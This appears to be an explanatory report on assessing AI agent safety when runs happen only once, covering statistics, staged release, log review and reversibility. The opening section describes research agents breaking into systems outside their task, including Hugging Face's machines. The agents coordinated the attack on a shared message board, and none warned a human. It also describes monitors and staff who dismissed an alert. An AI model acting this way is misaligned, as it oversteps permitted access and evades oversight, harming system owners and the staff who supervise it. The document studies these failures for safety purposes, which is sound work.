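OpenAI also created a new evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model had the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't name the model. It also doesn't give the original rate, which makes the result hard to interpret. If 10% of agents originally broke in, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 1,000, or about 20 agents out of 20,000. If even one of them shared its discovery, other agents could break in too. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in this evaluation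 could communicate.

For a third check, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that examines risky commands before they run, on some of the saved transcripts. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The agents weren't run again, so this check can't show whether they would have stopped or tried something else after a refusal.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But staff may not act on an alert. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents' earlier message board, and those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Investigators can use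 saved transcripts to test the monitor, but not to test whether staff will follow this rule.

### What reruns could still answer

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. The questions they left out included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a broader pattern. Reruns would help answer some of these much more than others.

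| Open question | Could reruns answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would the agents have caused more serious harm in other circumstances? | Partly, by resampling their decisions from edited records and running new groups in a sandbox |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Partly, if OpenAI kept versions of the model from different stages and tested each one |
| Was it part of a broader pattern? | Mostly no, because this requires a search through the records of other runs |
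| How well would new safeguards work? | Yes for the agents' reactions in a sandbox, but not for the decisions of staff |
| How much did the agents compromise in July? | No, because only records from the affected systems can show this |

Reruns could also separate the effects of impossible tasks and long working times, which are mixed together in the records. 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early. OpenAI could measure the two effects separately by giving some agents impossible tasks with short time limits and others solvable tasks with long ones.

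The question about more serious harm is the most important of these, but the records contain only limited evidence about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down, but they don't know what. Nobody can tell from the transcripts how far those agents would have gone.

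A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious, another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. At most six agents considered warning a human, and none did. Each of these decisions happened once. If OpenAI sampled the second agent's decision 1,000 times and it held back in 990, its restraint would be fairly dependable at that point, but if it held back in only 300, it was probably luck that the agent left the machines alone.

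OpenAI put the research model into restricted storage, so it could still run these tests. Resampling single decisions would be much safer than running the agents freely again. But to learn how far a whole group would go, OpenAI would have to run hundreds of copies of the model together and rely on a sandbox to contain them.

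## What can be learned when a run happens only once?

A company that can't rerun a billing job can still give the agent thousands of similar jobs. Each happens once, on live systems, but together they form a sample. Statisticians measure such a sample by its exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in runs, hours or miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 3 million runs without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in a million.

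Those runs also have to be comparable. If the developer updates the model after 1.5 million clean runs, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the new model may fail in situations that the old one handled. Moving the agent from small shops to hospitals has a similar effect. The old runs still provide some evidence about how the agent will perform after either change, but nobody knows how much.

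### What aircraft and cars have shown

Aerospace engineers have also faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs such as flight control, for which designers may allow only one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would need about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

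Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Each fault is rarer than the one before, so finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

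*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the easiest case, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

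A larger fleet has since covered most of the smallest distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It also reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply about three crashes where about 50 were expected, which is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. The evidence on deaths is weak. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over that distance, with a 9% chance of none, so even zero deaths would not have shown a lower death rate with 95% confidence.

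Waymo's results also depend on where the cars drive. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, independently analyzed about 50 million miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers had in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the taxis had 4% more. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the record can't support a claim about country roads. Similarly, a billing agent's record with small shops can't support a claim about other kinds of customers.

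Anyone using such records needs to know how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents with 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving in California. The monthly count of incidents rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell, though chance could explain both trends. The rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is doubtful because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. A developer that counts its agents' deletions but not their runs can't tell whether a rise in deletions means the agents are becoming more dangerous or are just being used more.

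The 3/*n* rule does not use anything the developer knew before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion, a researcher whose group reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem prefers to ask how much safe driving adds to earlier confidence. Suppose the billing agent either never deletes the table or deletes it once in 100,000 runs, and earlier tests leave a 10% chance that it is the kind that does. After 100,000 clean runs, that chance falls to about 4%. A developer who started at 50% would still be at 27%, and would need about 320,000 clean runs to reach 4%. Good evidence from before release can therefore replace many clean runs, but the conclusion is reliable only if the starting estimate is. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

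### What many copies add

Agents can gather exposure much faster than cars. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, but every additional mile needs a real car. A developer can start another copy of an agent in seconds. Ten thousand copies doing ten-hour runs back to back would finish 3 million runs in 125 days.

Copies of one model can be used to measure that model's failure rate because they all behave according to the same probabilities. But they often meet the same conditions at the same time. Suppose every copy reads the payment provider's help page, and on one day in 1,000 the page contains a misleading instruction that makes the agent charge customers twice. That day, all 24,000 jobs could go wrong together. For this failure, the company has 125 observations, one for each day of the trial, instead of 3 million.

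Shared faults also make it risky to have one copy check another. If the agent proposes a harmful deletion in 1 job out of 1,000, and a reviewer independently misses 1 in 1,000 of those, a harmful deletion gets through once in a million jobs. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misreads the table's name as the agent did in a tenth of those cases, one gets through once in 10,000 jobs.

Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Copies of one model have much more in common than those programs did, and models from different companies may still share training data. Developers can measure how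 often an agent and its reviewer both make the same frequent mistakes, but they can't measure whether the two overlap as much on mistakes that neither has made yet.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Companies often release software to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Each stage is a sample, and its size determines which failures the company can expect to see. The table covers a common failure and a rare one in a four-stage release.

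| Stage | Runs | Expected failures at 1 in 1,000 | Expected failures at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of seeing the rarer failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Volunteers | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| A tenth of customers | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| All customers, first month | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The company will almost certainly find the common failure by the second stage, and if it stops there, there will have been about ten cases at most. The rare failure has a 33% chance of reaching the full release unseen, and would then occur about ten times in the first month.

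The plan also limits how bad the next stage can reasonably be. After 111,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 37,000, and a failure at that rate would occur about 27 times in the next million runs. If each stage were only as large as all the earlier ones together, it would occur about 3 times in the next stage. The smaller stages would take longer, however, because getting from 1,000 runs to a million would require eleven stages instead of four.

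These numbers are based on the assumption that early users resemble later ones. Volunteers may be more careful than average, and staff may choose simple jobs. A failure that occurs only when hundreds of agents interact might not appear until the last stage.

The company must also notice the failure quickly. At a million jobs a month, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 happens about every three days, so a company that checks its records only once a month will find about ten cases when it could have stopped after the first. Ordinary programs often stop with an error message when something breaks, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that an agent can fail silently and continue to a wrong or unsafe result.

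Staging can prevent a second irreversible failure but not the first, because the company learns of the problem only after it has harmed somebody. This may be acceptable if one customer loses a week of invoices and the company pays for the damage, but not if a single failure could publish every customer's bank details. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for self-driving cars, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing liability. This spreads the cost of the first failures but doesn't prevent them, and Kalra and Paddock expect uncertainty to remain after the pilots.

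### Learning from runs that almost failed

A saved record can provide evidence about a failure that didn't happen, because it can show near misses and precursors. A near miss is a run in which the agent took the harmful action but something else prevented the harm, such as a database that rejected the delete command. A precursor is an earlier event that makes the failure more likely, such as the agent describing real customer records as test data. Both are more common than the failure, so a company needs far fewer runs to count them.

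Suppose the agent tries to delete the customer table in 30 of 100,000 jobs, and the database blocks every attempt because the agent lacks permission. If 1% of customers have mistakenly granted that permission, and the agent is as likely to try on their systems as on any other, it will delete the table in about 1 in 330,000 jobs. Without counting blocked attempts, the company would need about a million runs without a deletion to support a similar claim.

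The estimate depends on the 1%, which the company could find by checking its customers' settings. It has no similar data to check for a near miss that ended well because an engineer happened to be watching. The method also can't reveal failures without warning signs, in which one improbable choice leads straight to the harm. Even so, near misses are probably the most valuable part of an ordinary record, and a company that checks only whether the job succeeded will discard them.

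### Reading the records

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass rates don't show what happened during a run. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the code each count as one failed task. Successful runs can also involve harm. The paper cites an earlier study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy violation.

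Their own example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. After reading records from 13 models, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that broke the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The score is the chance that an agent completes a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models had almost never passed the faulty tasks reliably, since 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40% of 25 are both about ten. The average rose because that total was divided by half as many tasks.

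On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break policy. In the records, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores on the test. A company that compared only their scores would have missed this safety difference.

People can't read millions of records, so Kirgis and colleagues also tried language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that human reviewers had found faulty, along with nine they had found sound. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the faulty tasks and twelve of the sound ones. The human judgments are uncertain too, since a separate team at Amazon agreed with them on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

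For rare events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise making the search as sensitive as possible, because a person can easily check the few cases it finds. This works well when the failure is easy to define, since a program can pick out every delete command for a person to check. It works less well for vaguer failures. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 36% of sound tasks. If a judge flagged harmless runs at the same rate, a million harmless runs would produce 360,000 false alarms, which would take 30,000 hours to check at five minutes each. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, checking would take 83 hours.

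### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Failure attribution means finding where a run went wrong, and current methods usually pick the wrong step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the decisive step in each, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. An AI agent that could search the full records identified that step in 30.3% of cases and the responsible part of the system, such as the planner, in 65.9%.

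How well a company can explain a failure depends heavily on what it saves from the run. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs that the agents had read, accuracy fell from 30% to 19%, and to 17% when they also removed the description of the system. A company that stores only its agent's outputs will therefore often be unable to explain a failure, and it can't recover the missing inputs unless it can repeat the run.

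Chen and colleagues also let the searching agent restart the failed system from a suspected step, change something, and see what happened. Accuracy rose to 33.3%, but that is only six more correct answers among the 220 runs, so chance could explain the gain. Reruns should help because they can show whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but this experiment provides little evidence that current agents use them well.

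Later methods did somewhat better on another collection, Who&When. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated agent systems and in 29.1% of runs by hand-designed ones. When it missed, it usually chose a nearby step, which may be enough for an engineer who can read the surrounding steps.

The errors arise partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to blame one of those attempts. To correct for this, the researchers have a language model process the record, score each step by how unusual the model's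 internal activations are, and pass part of each score back to the earlier steps that received the most attention from the model.

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, this method found the exact step in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. On the hand-designed systems in Who&When, it scored 34%, or about ten of only 29 test runs. The method doesn't need marked steps to build its scores, though Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some to choose its settings. These studies used small models and larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

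Better models won't remove all the disagreement, because people disagree too. Chen and colleagues' experts reached 0.64 before discussing their answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. If the billing agent mistakes the customer table for test data at step 140, a reviewer approves its plan at step 200 and the agent deletes the table at step 312, an engineer could reasonably blame any of the three steps. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the reviewer's approval is the decisive step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Some failures build up gradually and have no decisive step.

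A company can review the record of a run as often as it likes, using better models or looking for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of when the run took place. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old runs this way. But the record still covers only one run. The company can work out from it whether the engineer's reply was ambiguous, but not whether the agent would have left the table intact if the reply had been clear. It can partly answer that question with prefix resampling, by changing the reply and sampling the agent's next action. To see what the agent would do after that, the company needs an environment it can restore.

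### Designing work so that it can be repeated

Companies can build such environments in advance. Four common measures make an agent's actions easier to reverse or repeat, and each has gaps.

| Measure | Main costs | Actions it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Storage, practice in restoring them, and the loss of work done since the last one | Sending or publishing data |
| Staging copy, a duplicate system where the agent prepares changes | Keeping the copy current and reviewing changes before release | Real payments, and conversations with real people |
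| Delayed execution | Waiting, and someone to check the queue | Urgent actions, and mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Undo | Building and testing a reverse for every tool | Anything that people have already read, copied or acted on |

A backup protects against the billing agent only if the agent can't delete it too, so the company should keep it under a separate login. Restoring the backup also affects everyone else who uses the database. If the last backup is from midnight and the agent deletes the table at four in the afternoon, the company loses sixteen hours of orders unless it has also logged each change.

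A staging copy does the most to make repeated runs possible, because the company can run the agent many times from the same starting state before releasing anything. A hundred runs of the billing job would cost $2,000 at the illustrative price of $20 per run. If three of them deleted the customer table, the company would learn of a serious risk without losing any data. A hundred clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so this testing can protect one important job against a fairly likely failure but not against a rare one. The live database also keeps changing during the ten-hour run, and someone has to reconcile the agent's changes with the new orders.

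Delayed execution gives the company time to resample a decision before it takes effect. Suppose the agent is about to email 5,000 customers. While the message waits, the company could sample the same decision 100 times for about a dollar. If the agent chose to send such an email in only two of the samples, a person should review the message before it goes out. This catches unusual choices but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent has to wait for each result, three one-hour holds would also extend a ten-hour job to thirteen hours.

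The simplest form of undo is a delete command that hides the data for 30 days before erasing it. This uses extra storage and may conflict with a customer's legal right to have data erased promptly. Other reversals are less complete. The company can refund a mistaken charge, but a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime has still been harmed.

If these measures made 90% of irreversible actions reversible, the average 400-step run would contain 0.3 irreversible actions instead of three, at the rate in Anthropic's data. About 27% of runs would still contain at least one. For the actions that remain irreversible, the company can require a person's approval or deny the agent permission to take them. Either way, the agent does less of the job on its own, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully.
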